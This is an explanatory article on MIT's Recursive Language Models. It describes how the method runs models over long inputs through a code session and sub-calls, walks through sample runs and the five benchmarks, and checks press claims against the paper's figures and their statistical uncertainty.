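# Benchmark results of MIT's Recursive Language Models against retrieval and long context windows

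## The long-input problem and the reported result

A recursive language model (RLM) is a way of running an ordinary large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on texts too long for it to handle well in one reading. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method in 2025. Their software keeps the long text outside the model, and the model writes short programs to look through it. The trade press and social media picked up the benchmark results in early 2026. By spring, people were repeating a strong version of the results, that the method had beaten both document search and million-token input limits on every benchmark tested, and for less money.

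### Context windows and context rot

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The newsletter article *Context As An External Variable* lists a window of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 400,000 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts GPT-5's limit at 272,000. The figures differ because OpenAI includes the model's output in the 400,000. The 272,000 is the room left for input, around 200,000 words, or a couple of novels.

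Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input gets longer, even when the input fits in the window. The name comes from a study by the database company Chroma, which *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026) treats as the standard account of the effect. That essay classes rot as a problem of quality, not capacity. An input over the limit usually produces an error message, but rot is harder to notice because the answers are just as fluent and more often wrong. Zhang explains rot more loosely in Scientific American's short profile *Alex L. Zhang* (2026), where he describes a model that can do task A and task B separately but does worse when given both together.

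How fast accuracy falls as the input grows depends on the task. Models once had trouble with the "needle in a haystack" test, in which they must find a single fact planted in unrelated text. Zhang and colleagues note that frontier models now pass it reliably at a million tokens and more. The same models fail at much shorter lengths on information-dense tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every part of the input. An example is counting how many of the 3,000 search-engine questions in a file are about a place. Each added question makes the counting task larger, whereas the needle test still requires finding only one fact. Rot in current models is therefore more visible on information-dense tasks than on needle tests, the opposite of what InfoQ's *MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks* (2026) reports.

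### The usual remedies

Model makers have mostly responded with larger context windows. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super accepts up to a million tokens, according to the newsletter issue *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. On 2 December 2026, the company Subquadratic announced a model with a 4-million-token window in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*.

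A standard model compares every token with the others, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work of comparing them. Subquadratic's design skips most of these comparisons. The company reports 92.6% at the full 4 million tokens on RULER, a suite built largely around needle-style tests. It reports 68% on LongBench v2, whose questions require reasoning over long documents. The lower score on LongBench v2 fits the pattern above, although the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

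Zhang's own objection to ever larger windows is about training data. In *MIT’s new ‘recursive’ framework lets LLMs process 10 million tokens*, a report for the trade site VentureBeat, Dickson (2026) quotes him on an "entropy argument" that the number of training examples a model needs grows exponentially as the window it can really use gets larger. The report doesn't include the derivation, so the argument is hard to judge.

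Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead gives the model less to read. A program splits a collection of documents into passages, ranks them against the question and passes only the top few to the model. Some systems rank passages by the words they share with the question, using a standard formula called BM25. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent what a passage is about. RAG works well when a few passages contain the answer, but it is close to useless for counting the place questions because the total can't be found in a few lines.

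The label "RAG" is also loose. In an annotated talk, *P1: I don't use RAG, I just retrieve documents*, the speaker argues that only the crudest form of RAG, "brute-forcing everything with a single vector", is obsolete, and that better retrieval has replaced it, rather than long context windows. So a comparison with "RAG" could be with a forty-line keyword script or with a search system that a team spent years tuning.

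Compaction is common in agents, programs in which a model works through many steps and accumulates a history. Whenever the context window fills, the model summarizes what it has read so far and continues from the summary. It therefore has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will require. This is Zhang and colleagues' main objection, since compaction relies on the assumption that early details can safely be dropped to make room for new ones.

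Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) measured the loss in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. They trained one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with five ways of managing its history, including a complete plain-text log it could search. On the ContextBench benchmark, the model reached 95–97% accuracy with the searchable log and at most 21% with the methods that discard material. On BCP-Multi, another of their tests, the log led summarization by only 8.8 percentage points. How much summarization reduces accuracy evidently depends on how often the lost details come up again.

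An RLM keeps the whole input outside the context window by loading it as a variable into a REPL, a programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. The root model receives the question but, at first, little more about the text than its length. It then writes code to print a few lines, search for a word or cut the text into sections. The code can also make a sub-call, which runs a language model on a section and stores the reply. Because the text isn't summarized or filtered by a ranking formula beforehand, the root model can access any part of it. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from out-of-core algorithms, which let a database system process more data than fits in memory by fetching pieces from disk. To the user, an RLM looks like any other language model, taking in a string of text and returning another.

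### Authors and versions

In October 2025, six weeks into his first year of graduate school, Zhang published the blog post that introduced RLMs. (Scientific American tells the story but puts it in 2024.) Of his two co-authors, Kraska works on database systems and Khattab has a background in search, which is relevant because some people later called RLMs a "RAG-killer". Before joining MIT in 2025, Khattab created ColBERT, a well-known retrieval model that was downloaded over 10 million times in May 2026 alone (Woods, 2026, *Solving AI’s ‘Last Mile’ Problem with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Omar Khattab*).

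Zhang and colleagues published the paper on 31 December 2025, after the blog post, and have revised it twice. In the first version, they tested RLMs built on GPT-5 and on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. They compared each RLM with its base model, which had the whole input in its window and no tools. They also compared it with an agent that used compaction, and with CodeAct, an agent that writes and runs code but still has the input in its window. On tasks where search made sense, CodeAct also had a BM25 search tool. Finally, they tested the RLM without its sub-calls to see how much those contributed.

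The revision of 28 January 2026 added a stronger system for comparison, a CodeAct agent that could make its own sub-calls. It also added a version of Qwen3-8B that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) to work as an RLM.

The revision of 11 May 2026 added coding agents that can open and search files, including Anthropic's Claude Code. It also added RLMs with recursion depths of 2 and 3, whose sub-calls can go to other RLMs as well as plain models. The stated maximum length in the tests of increasingly long inputs rose from 2^18 tokens (about 262,000) to 2^20 (slightly over a million).

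The first press reports appeared before either revision, and the most extreme version of the claim appeared before the second. The comparisons they reported between RLMs and the alternatives did not yet include a coding agent like Claude Code.

### The claim as it circulated

Some of the strong wording comes from the paper itself. According to the first version's abstract, RLMs "dramatically outperform" base models and common long-context methods on four tasks, at "comparable (or cheaper)" cost. The introduction describes them more broadly as outperforming "all other approaches at long-context processing". In context, that means all the approaches in the paper's comparison, but the phrase is easy to quote without that context.

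Early press coverage stayed fairly close to this result. Harvey (2026) wrote in eWeek on 13 January 2026, in *MIT Just Solved AI’s Memory Problem (And It’s Brilliantly Simple)*, that RLMs "beat both base models and common workarounds" at comparable cost. InfoQ was more careful that month, reporting only that the RLM had outperformed other strategies "such as context compaction".

Dickson's VentureBeat report of 20 January contains all the figures that later circulated, and appears to be the earliest reliable press account to do so. It links the 10 million tokens to the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, and the scores of 0.04 and 58 to GPT-5 and a different benchmark, OOLONG-Pairs. When Dickson asked about retrieval, Zhang said that RLMs "work in tandem with standard retrieval methods like RAG" and do not replace them.

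Three months later, on 23 April, gentic.news' *MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks* (2026) presented the RLM as an architecture that "eliminates the need" for RAG. It reported that a "standard model" had scored 0.04 and the RLM 58.00 on "the hardest long-context reasoning benchmarks", using the plural but naming none. It described the RLM's cost as lower, where the original paper had said "comparable (or cheaper)". The article also contrasted the method with the race for bigger context windows, citing Google's million-token Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is how million-token windows came to be included among the things the RLM was said to have beaten.

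The article is a poor source. The site marks it as AI-generated, and its stated basis is a tweet from an account called @HowToAI_. It says the code is not yet public, although InfoQ and VentureBeat had both reported in January that it was on GitHub. It also says that RAG summarizes documents, which confuses RAG with compaction. It does warn that the comparison might rest on a single test set.

The main results table in the paper's first version reports both scores for OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions written for the paper to be extremely information-dense. GPT-5 reading the input directly scored 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 100, which means 0.04% and not 4%. The RLM built on GPT-5 scored 58.00. Gentic.news divided one score by the other to get a "1,450x improvement", but the near-zero baseline undercuts that figure. Had GPT-5 scored 0.4, which would have been just as useless, the same division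 would have given 145. The scores do support the conclusion that GPT-5 on its own had almost no success on these questions and the RLM had substantial success.

The inputs in that column, where GPT-5 scored 0.04, are about 32,000 tokens long, roughly an eighth of what the model can take in. The 10 million comes from another column of the table, for BrowseComp-Plus, where each question has to be answered from 1,000 documents totaling between 6 and 11 million tokens. No test gave a standard model and an RLM 10 million tokens and produced scores of 0.04 and 58, although a quick reading of the circulated claim suggests that one did. An input of 10 million tokens does not fit in GPT-5's window.

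InfoQ and Harvey both report that RLMs handle inputs 100 times longer than the underlying model can, following the abstract's "up to two orders of magnitude". The longest inputs in the table are 11 million tokens, about 40 times GPT-5's limit of 272,000. That is still a very large extension, and "two orders of magnitude" may be acceptable as a rounded figure, but "100 times" implies more precision than the measurements support.

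Even with the numbers in the correct columns, assessing the broad claim requires more detail about the comparisons. Readers need to know which retrieval method the RLM was compared with, and whether the search tool got a fair chance on tasks where search helps. They also need to know whose context windows it was compared with, how large they were, and how full. "Every benchmark" refers to a handful of tests that the authors chose, including one they wrote, so it matters which tests show a clear lead and whether the lead holds with a model other than GPT-5. The claim of lower cost also needs a stated baseline, and it matters whether it applies only to the typical question or to the expensive ones too.

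## How a recursive language model answers a question

Zhang and colleagues define an RLM in about ten lines of pseudocode, Algorithm 1. It sets up a programming session and then repeats a short loop until an answer is ready. For example, a user might ask how many of the 3,000 search-engine questions in the file are about a place.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

The software first opens a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), an interactive coding session, and stores the whole input in it as a variable. In an RLM, a language model writes the code for this session instead of a person. The software also adds a function, named `llm_query` in the experiments, that sends a piece of text to a language model and returns the reply. Each use of this function is called a sub-call.

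The root model then gets its first message, which in Algorithm 1 contains the length of the input, a short prefix of it and an explanation of how to access the rest. The message stays the same size whether the file contains 3,000 questions or 3 million.

The root model replies with code. It might begin by printing a few lines to see how the file is laid out. For the place questions, it could then write something like this:

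```
labels = []
for line in lines:
    labels.append(llm_query("Is this about a place? Answer yes or no. " + line))
print(labels.count("yes"))
```

Ordinary code can't reliably identify questions about places, because no list of keywords would cover them all, so the loop sends each line to a language model and uses Python only for counting.

The REPL runs the code, keeps the new variables and collects anything the code printed. The software adds the code and a trimmed version of the printed output to the root model's history, then calls the root model again. In the example, the 3,000 replies stay in `labels`, and the root model receives only the total. If the total looks wrong, the root model can print some of the labels and try again.

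Trimming the printout is essential because otherwise one command to print the input would put all of it into the context window, and the RLM would again be reading the text directly. *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a version of the method that the company built for its own use. By default, this version shows the root model at most 8,192 characters of printout per turn, or around 2,000 tokens.

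Even trimmed printouts accumulate in the root model's context window, which limits how many turns it can take. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens of code and printout, the window is full after K/c turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn, GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens allows 136 turns, or slightly fewer because the instructions also take up space. Qwen3-8B's window of 32,768 tokens would allow only 16.

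A single turn can start thousands of sub-calls, so this bound doesn't limit how much text an RLM can process. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the bound fundamental, because the history could also go into a variable. Their software page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, lists an option that avoids it by automatically summarizing the running history. This is compaction, which they criticize in other agents, but it probably does less harm here because the input remains intact in its variable and the root model can look up lost details again.

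The loop ends when the code sets a variable called Final. The software returns the contents of that variable to the user.

### How this differs from an ordinary agent

For contrast, Zhang and colleagues also present Algorithm 2, an agent that can run code, search, and call another model. It is a simplified composite, not a particular product. It closely resembles an RLM but has three limits that an RLM avoids.

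Algorithm 2 limits the length of the input because it starts by putting the user's whole text into the model's history. A text of more than K tokens doesn't fit, so the agent has to use compaction. Its search tool can fetch other material but doesn't shorten the user's text. The root model of an RLM instead gets only a "symbolic handle", which in practice is the name of a variable. Code can use that name to search, cut or copy the text without passing any of it through the window, so the input can be many times longer than K.

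Other systems have handles too. Many coding agents can open a file piece by piece, so giving them the input as a file (context offloading) removes the same limit. Zhang and colleagues object that these agents still fill their windows with the pieces they fetch. That happens after the agent opens the file, so the objection depends on the other two differences.

Algorithm 2 also limits the length of the answer, because the model has to write it out token by token within its window. An RLM can instead assemble its answer in a variable and return the variable. In one run that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the code put together a list of 18,731 pairs of user IDs, about 280,000 characters long, but the root model wrote only the few lines of code that joined them. This makes no difference for questions with a one-word answer.

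The remaining limit is on the number of sub-calls. In Algorithm 2, calling another model is a separate action and the model has to write out each request in full, so it can delegate a handful of tasks but not thousands. In an RLM, a sub-call is a function in the code, so it can go inside a loop. A few lines of code can make the 1,000 calls needed to examine every line of a 1,000-line text, or the 499,500 needed to examine every pair of lines. Zhang and colleagues express this as Ω(|P|) and Ω(|P|²), meaning that the number of calls can grow at least in proportion to the length of the input P, or to its square. They suggest that this is the most important of the three differences. But it only describes what the design permits, and half a million calls to a language model would rarely be practical.

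Algorithm 2 describes many agents from 2025 fairly well, but commercial products have since moved closer to the RLM. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have started calling tools and other agents as functions in code.

### The tested set-up

In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root model, at medium reasoning effort, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues chose this pairing to balance ability and cost.

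The recursion depth was 1, so the sub-calls went to a plain model without its own REPL. In the set-up behind the best-known results, GPT-5 calls a smaller model that can't call anything, so the term "recursive" fits only loosely. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* explains the name differently, saying that the whole system is itself a language model because it turns text into text, and that it works by calling language models.

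At depth 2 or more, the root model has a second function, `rlm_query`, which starts a complete RLM on part of the input. The new RLM has its own REPL and can make its own sub-calls. At the deepest level allowed, `rlm_query` makes a plain call instead. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab use depth 1 in their main comparisons. They argue that greater depth doesn't increase what an RLM can express, and that depth 1 allows a direct comparison with coding agents that call sub-agents. Before RLMs, *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had one REPL open another to break a task into subtasks. The new REPL shares no variables with the one that opened it, and it passes its result back with a special command.

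A plain sub-call reads its piece of the input as any model would, so context rot can affect it too. GPT-5's instructions in the experiments put the limit for a sub-call at about 500,000 characters, or roughly 125,000 tokens. On an information-dense task, a piece that long could easily cause context rot, the problem the RLM is supposed to solve. The method works best when the root model cuts the text into pieces small enough to read accurately, but Algorithm 1 doesn't guarantee that it will.

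Zhang and colleagues used the same system prompt, or set of instructions, for GPT-5 on every task. For Qwen3-Coder they added only a warning against making too many sub-calls. The prompt contains general advice. In it, they urge the model to use sub-calls "as much as possible", suggest sending ten documents at a time, and give worked examples in code. In one example, the code splits a text into chunks, makes a sub-call with the same question for each chunk, and makes a final sub-call to combine the answers. In a recorded run on a 900,000-token codebase, GPT-5 chose essentially this method and adapted it.

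The prompt also describes the input slightly differently from Algorithm 1. The pseudocode treats everything the user sends as one string, but the prompt separates the query from its context, the text in the variable "context". It gives the context's type, total length and the length of each chunk, but no prefix, so the root model has to print the opening to see how the text begins.

The biggest departure from Algorithm 1 is that the root model ends a run by writing a tag in its reply instead of setting a variable called Final. It either types the answer inside a FINAL tag or names a variable to return inside a FINAL_VAR tag. An answer typed inside FINAL has the same length limit as an answer from Algorithm 2. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes submitted a plan as the final answer. In Qwen3-Coder runs that they collected as training data, the model misused FINAL in 16% of turns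 and FINAL_VAR in 13%.

### A successful run: BrowseComp-Plus query 74

This question came with 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times GPT-5's input limit. It describes a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and a township that holds a yearly festival named after the stew. The task is to name the winner of the beauty pageant held in the year of the festival's thirteenth anniversary.

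GPT-5 began with a keyword search. It wrote a Python function that goes through the documents in order and returns each match with 400 characters of text on either side, stopping after five matches per keyword. It searched for nine keywords, including "beauty pageant", which came from the question. The keywords "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew), "bagoong" (a fermented fish paste), "Agoo" (a town) and "La Union" (the town's province) were not in the question, so GPT-5 must have supplied them from its training. It therefore had a good candidate for the festival before reading any of the documents.

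The search took 0.16 seconds. It could return at most 45 snippets, or about 9,000 tokens, which is around a thousandth of the collection.

One snippet came from document 6 (the seventh in the list, because Python counts from zero). GPT-5 sent the full document to GPT-5-mini with a list of questions about the festival, the anniversary and the pageant. According to the reply, the article was about the 2017 Dinengdeng Festival in Agoo, which had been running "for 13 years now", and Maria Camille Dalmacio won Miss Agoo 2017.

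GPT-5 made two more sub-calls to check the answer. The first sent the same article again and requested the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner on a single line. The second removed the middle name from that line. GPT-5 then returned "Maria Dalmacio", the correct answer.

The two checks could catch a misreading, but they would probably have confirmed the wrong name if document 6 had been about the wrong festival. One was a second reading of the same article, and the other used only the returned line of text.

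This run resembles RAG in that a search picked out a few passages and a model read them. The main difference is that GPT-5 wrote the search itself and could have changed the keywords or the search method after seeing the results. Language models read very little of the input, which was enough here because a single article contained the answer.

### A failed run: OOLONG-Pairs query 3

Here Qwen3-Coder was the root model. The input was a list of 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user ID, and came to only about 32,000 tokens. The task was to list every pair of users who both had at least one question in either of two categories, "description and abstract concept" and "abbreviation". The input didn't give the categories, so a model had to infer them from each question's wording.

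Qwen3-Coder's first turn went well. It printed the file's first 500 characters, split the file into lines and sent them to sub-calls in batches of 100, with instructions to label each question. Eight sub-calls covered the whole file. Ordinary Python code then grouped the labels by user and found 131 users with a question in one of the two categories. A loop paired each user with every other, giving 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs, and the code stored the list in `final_result`.

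The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users, but the number of sub-calls did not, because the language model only had to label each question once. Plain code could then do the pairing in a fraction of a second. An RLM may therefore need far fewer sub-calls than there are pairs, even on a benchmark designed around pairs.

The list was now complete and, assuming the labels were right, correct. Qwen3-Coder tried to return it with FINAL_VAR, but the run didn't end. The model spent the next few turns checking its work by printing the first and last pairs and some statistics. Then it started over, labeling the questions with new sub-calls, and went through this process five times. When the software prompted it for a final answer after 11 steps, it typed out an incorrect answer itself instead of returning the variable.

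Zhang and colleagues suggest two likely causes: they had not tuned the prompt for Qwen3-Coder, and the model had not been trained as an RLM. The way runs end also contributed. Qwen3-Coder had already produced the correct list with code, but the set-up also accepted typed answers, so the model could bypass the variable and write the answer from its own history instead. It did so even though the list was probably too long to type reliably.

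In Prime Intellect's version, the root model has to put its answer in a variable with two fields, "content" and "ready", instead of typing it as a reply. It can revise the content as often as necessary, and the run ends only when the code sets "ready" to true. In this version, Qwen3-Coder could not have submitted a typed reply in place of the stored list, but it could still have overwritten a good list during one of its five repeats or never marked the list as ready.

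## The five benchmarks and how they are scored

Zhang and colleagues chose their benchmarks to test a hypothesis about context rot, that models start to fail at shorter input lengths when the task is more complex. They therefore sort the tasks by how the work grows with the input. The work is constant in a needle test and linear in counting the place questions, where it grows in proportion to the file. It is quadratic in a task about every pair of entries, where doubling the entries from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

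| Benchmark | Questions | Input length in tokens | Growth of the work | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 50 | from about 8,000 up | constant | right or wrong |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | 150 | 6 to 11 million | constant | right or wrong |
| LongBench-v2 CodeQA | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | constant | right or wrong, four choices |
| OOLONG, trec_coarse | 50 | 131,000 | linear | partial credit for numbers, exact match otherwise |
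| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | quadratic | F1 |

The lengths given for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are from the main results. Zhang and colleagues also ran both benchmarks at a series of other lengths, and they used S-NIAH only in that series. In the May 2026 revision, they also use MRCRv2 and LongCoT-mini for separate experiments on training and on long chains of reasoning.

In the main results, the tasks that depend on the largest share of their input also have the shortest inputs. A low score on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000 tokens and a high one on BrowseComp-Plus at 8 million are therefore weak evidence about the effect of length. Measuring that effect requires keeping the task the same while the input grows, as in the series.

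### Finding a fixed number of things

S-NIAH, short for "single needle in a haystack", comes from *RULER* (2024). The model has to report a specific phrase or number planted in a long text. *RULER* tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models with perfect scores on the usual needle test got worse at almost everything else in the suite as the inputs grew.

S-NIAH is therefore most useful as a control, because a current model should do well on it at any length that fits in its context window. It is also easy for an RLM, which can find the needle with a keyword search, without a language model reading the text. The RLM's system prompt includes a worked example of nearly the same task, searching a long text for a "magic number", but S-NIAH is probably too easy for the overlap to matter much.

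BrowseComp-Plus is much harder, although the amount of relevant material is still fixed. A typical question, like the one about the vegetable stew and the beauty pageant, strings together several obscure clues and has a short answer that is easy to check. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web. They built a fixed collection of documents for the questions because the live web keeps changing, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly.

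Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and marking the passages that justified the clues. After this, 830 of the original questions remained. Each has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, and the annotators marked an average of 2.9 documents per question as "gold", meaning that they contain the answer. To make the search difficult, the team also had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and kept about 76 results per question as "hard negatives", which are pages that look relevant but don't help. The full collection has 100,195 documents.

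The questions appear to be sound. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the supporting documents, it answered 93.49% correctly, and annotators who reviewed the questions it missed concluded that all of those were answerable too. Nearly all of the difficulty is in finding the documents. In the original benchmark, GPT-4.1 also grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

Zhang and colleagues drew 150 of the 830 questions at random and gave the system 1,000 documents for each instead of the full collection. These included the evidence and gold documents, with the rest chosen at random. At an average of 5,179 words per document, 1,000 documents contain about 5.2 million words, or 7 million tokens, which is within the stated range.

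The 1,000 documents are a very long input for a language model but a small collection for a search engine. About six of them contain the evidence, compared with six in 100,000 in the full benchmark. If the rest were drawn evenly from the whole collection, each document had about a 1% chance of being included, so a typical question would keep only about one of its 76 hard negatives.

This makes the search much easier. A document ranked 1,000th in the full collection has 999 others ahead of it, but in a random 1% sample it would have about ten. Chen and colleagues searched the full collection using each whole question as the query. The top 1,000 results contained 13.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 76.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding model. In the 1,000-document version, roughly the top ten results should contain similar shares, so a single search with a good embedding model could put most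 of the evidence into an ordinary context window. Because the search is easier, scores on this version aren't comparable with published scores on the full benchmark.

CodeQA is the code part of LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) lists 50 questions about code repositories, with a median length of 167,000 words. Zhang and colleagues report only even percentages for CodeQA, which is consistent with using all 50 questions, each worth two percentage points.

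One of the questions comes with a 900,000-token repository for fine-tuning image generators. The model has to choose the correct statement from four paragraph-long options. The correct one describes preparing captioned images and editing a configuration file before training. A wrong one describes the repository's job system in convincing detail but incorrectly says that the jobs run in parallel. To tell them apart, a model has to read the right few files, and Zhang and colleagues treat the number of files needed as fixed, however large the repository is.

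CodeQA questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25%, and a score in the twenties is no evidence that a system read anything. Human experts scored 44%, but that is a weak measure of what people can do. They could search the files and answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, and they spent a median of only 6.4 minutes.

Bai and colleagues also selected for difficulty by sending a question back for revision if three fast models all answered it correctly or a human reviewer did so within three minutes. In a final check of 70 questions from the whole set, they found two that weren't completely correct and estimated an error rate of around 3%. If the code questions are typical, one or two of the 50 have a faulty answer key, which alone could account for a difference of two to four points between systems.

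### Counting with OOLONG

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are simple for each line but hard for the whole file. Its synthetic half draws on ten existing datasets of short labeled texts. Zhang and colleagues use one of these, trec_coarse, which supplied the place questions and the file in the failed Qwen3-Coder run. A typical entry gives a date, a user ID and a question such as "What is a tonne?" Each question belongs to one of six categories, which the file does not label: numeric value, entity, location, human being, abbreviation, and description and abstract concept.

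One such file is 131,000 tokens long and has 3,182 questions. In a sample task, the model has to decide whether "description and abstract concept" is more common than, less common than or as common as "numeric value". The answer to other tasks is a count, a date or a user ID.

For most of these, the score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Counts earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|error|

If the right count is 500 and the system answers 498, it scores 0.75² = 0.56. If it answers 490, which is only 2% off, it scores 0.75¹⁰ = 0.06. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two counts, so an answer of 5 where the right count is 15 also scores 0.06.

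This makes it hard to score well on counts in long files. A system that labels 99% of 3,182 lines correctly still makes about 32 mistakes. Some will cancel out, because missing one location question and wrongly labeling another line as one leaves the total unchanged, but a small imbalance loses most of the credit. "More common or less common" tasks allow far more errors. If one category leads by 200, a system can mislabel dozens of lines and still get full marks. An average of 50 could therefore come from many near misses or from getting half the tasks exactly right.

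OOLONG partly measures whether a model will attempt a tedious task and finish it. A system that declines to answer scores zero, which is worse than guessing, since a random choice among "more", "less" and "the same" is right a third of the time. Bertsch and colleagues found that with inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 32%. GPT-5.2 was right more often when it did answer (52.8% against 44.5%) but had a much lower overall score. Other models used their whole token allowance on reasoning and never gave an answer.

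The labels are fairly clean. Bertsch and colleagues removed any line that two mid-range models both misclassified, which in trec_coarse meant only two questions. In another experiment, they put the correct labels in the input, and scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, depending on the model. So for a model reading the file directly, most of the difficulty is in picking out the right lines and adding them up, rather than in deciding what each question is about.

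An RLM can do this adding up in Python. Bertsch and colleagues had already noted that a system could in theory label each line with a model and total the labels in code. They defend the test because real users upload a long file and ask a question about it without first dividing the task into steps. That is a fair defense of OOLONG as a test of models, but trec_coarse, with one independent item per line, is close to an ideal case for an RLM. The benchmark's second half, OOLONG-real, has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. It is harder because players may discuss one event over many turns or revise it later, so cutting the text into lines doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues report OOLONG scores only for trec_coarse.

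Some OOLONG tasks don't need the labels. Bertsch and colleagues list templates that ask which user or date appears most often, and a few lines of Python can answer those exactly from the IDs and dates. Zhang and colleagues say the tasks always involve the meaning of the entries, but these templates don't. Any of the 50 tasks that use these templates would be trivial for a system with a REPL but laborious for a model without one.

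Bertsch and colleagues set aside trec_coarse and one other dataset for validation, and their published rankings average the remaining eight. An RLM's score on trec_coarse therefore isn't directly comparable to those rankings.

### Listing pairs with OOLONG-Pairs

Zhang and colleagues wrote the 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks, using the same lists of questions and labels. The answer to each task is the full list of matching pairs of users. In the first ten, both users in a pair must meet the same condition, such as having at least one question about a location or an abbreviation, and five of these also limit the dates. In the other ten, the two users must meet different conditions. For example, one task pairs a user who has at least two numeric-value questions with a user who has at least one question about a location and one about a human being.

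The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the listed pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct pairs that are on the list:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the failed Qwen3-Coder run, the code found 131 users and 8,515 pairs. Suppose these are the right users and another system finds only 120 of them. It lists 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs, all correct. Precision is 1, recall is 7,140 / 8,515 = 0.84, and F1 is about 0.91 instead of 1. Missing 8% of the users removes 16% of the pairs, because each missing user removes every pair that included them.

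An answer like this is longer than the input it is about. Each pair takes up about 15 characters, so 8,515 pairs come to roughly 128,000 characters, while the input for that task is 76,803 characters long.

The test therefore measures writing as well as reading. A model that labels all 787 questions correctly and works out who qualifies, but stops after typing the first 100 pairs, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 100 / 8,515. Its F1 is 0.02, or 2 on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored 0.04 on that scale when it read the input directly. This may partly reflect misunderstanding and partly a failure to type out thousands of lines, and F1 can't separate the two. An RLM avoids the typing by returning a variable.

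The "quadratic" label also needs qualifying, because it applies mainly to a model that has to do the pairing and the writing itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that many questions about pairs have shortcuts, such as calculating the number of pairs directly from the number of users. They closed off that shortcut by requiring the whole list, which does make the answer grow with the square of the number of users. But as in the failed run, code can do the pairing once each line is labeled. For a system that can run code, the reading in OOLONG-Pairs grows linearly, as in OOLONG.

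This doesn't make the benchmark invalid. People do sometimes need long lists from a pile of records, and the correct answers come from labels that another team had already checked. But *Recursive Language Models* introduced both the method and the task, and the task rewards two things an RLM does especially well, so the results are better evidence of what the method can do than of how often users will need it.

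### How much 20 or 50 questions can show

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample. A system that scores 62% on these 50 questions might have scored 55% or 70% on another 50 of the same kind. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation. For a share p of right answers to n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On CodeQA, the RLM built on GPT-5 scored 62% and the compaction agent 58%, according to Zhang and colleagues. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points, for the RLM and 7.0 points for the compaction agent. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(6.9² + 7.0²) = 9.8 points. A 95% interval for the RLM's 4-point lead, which extends about two standard errors each way, would then run from 15 points behind to 23 points ahead.

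Both systems answered the same 50 questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise, but it wouldn't make the RLM's lead statistically significant. A score of 62% is 31 right answers and 58% is 29, so the lead is two questions. In the case most favorable to the RLM, the systems differed on only those two questions and the RLM won both. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, one of them would win both questions half the time by chance.

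Two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 31 points to stand out clearly with 20 questions, about 20 points with 50 questions, and about 11 points with the 150 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues also tested how performance changes as they add documents to BrowseComp-Plus, but they used only 20 of the 150 questions, so small differences in that test mean very little. Very large differences are reliable even in a small sample. On OOLONG-Pairs, for example, the standard error of the RLM's score of 58 is at most about 11 points if the tasks are independent, and the gap to GPT-5's score of 0.04 is more than five times that.

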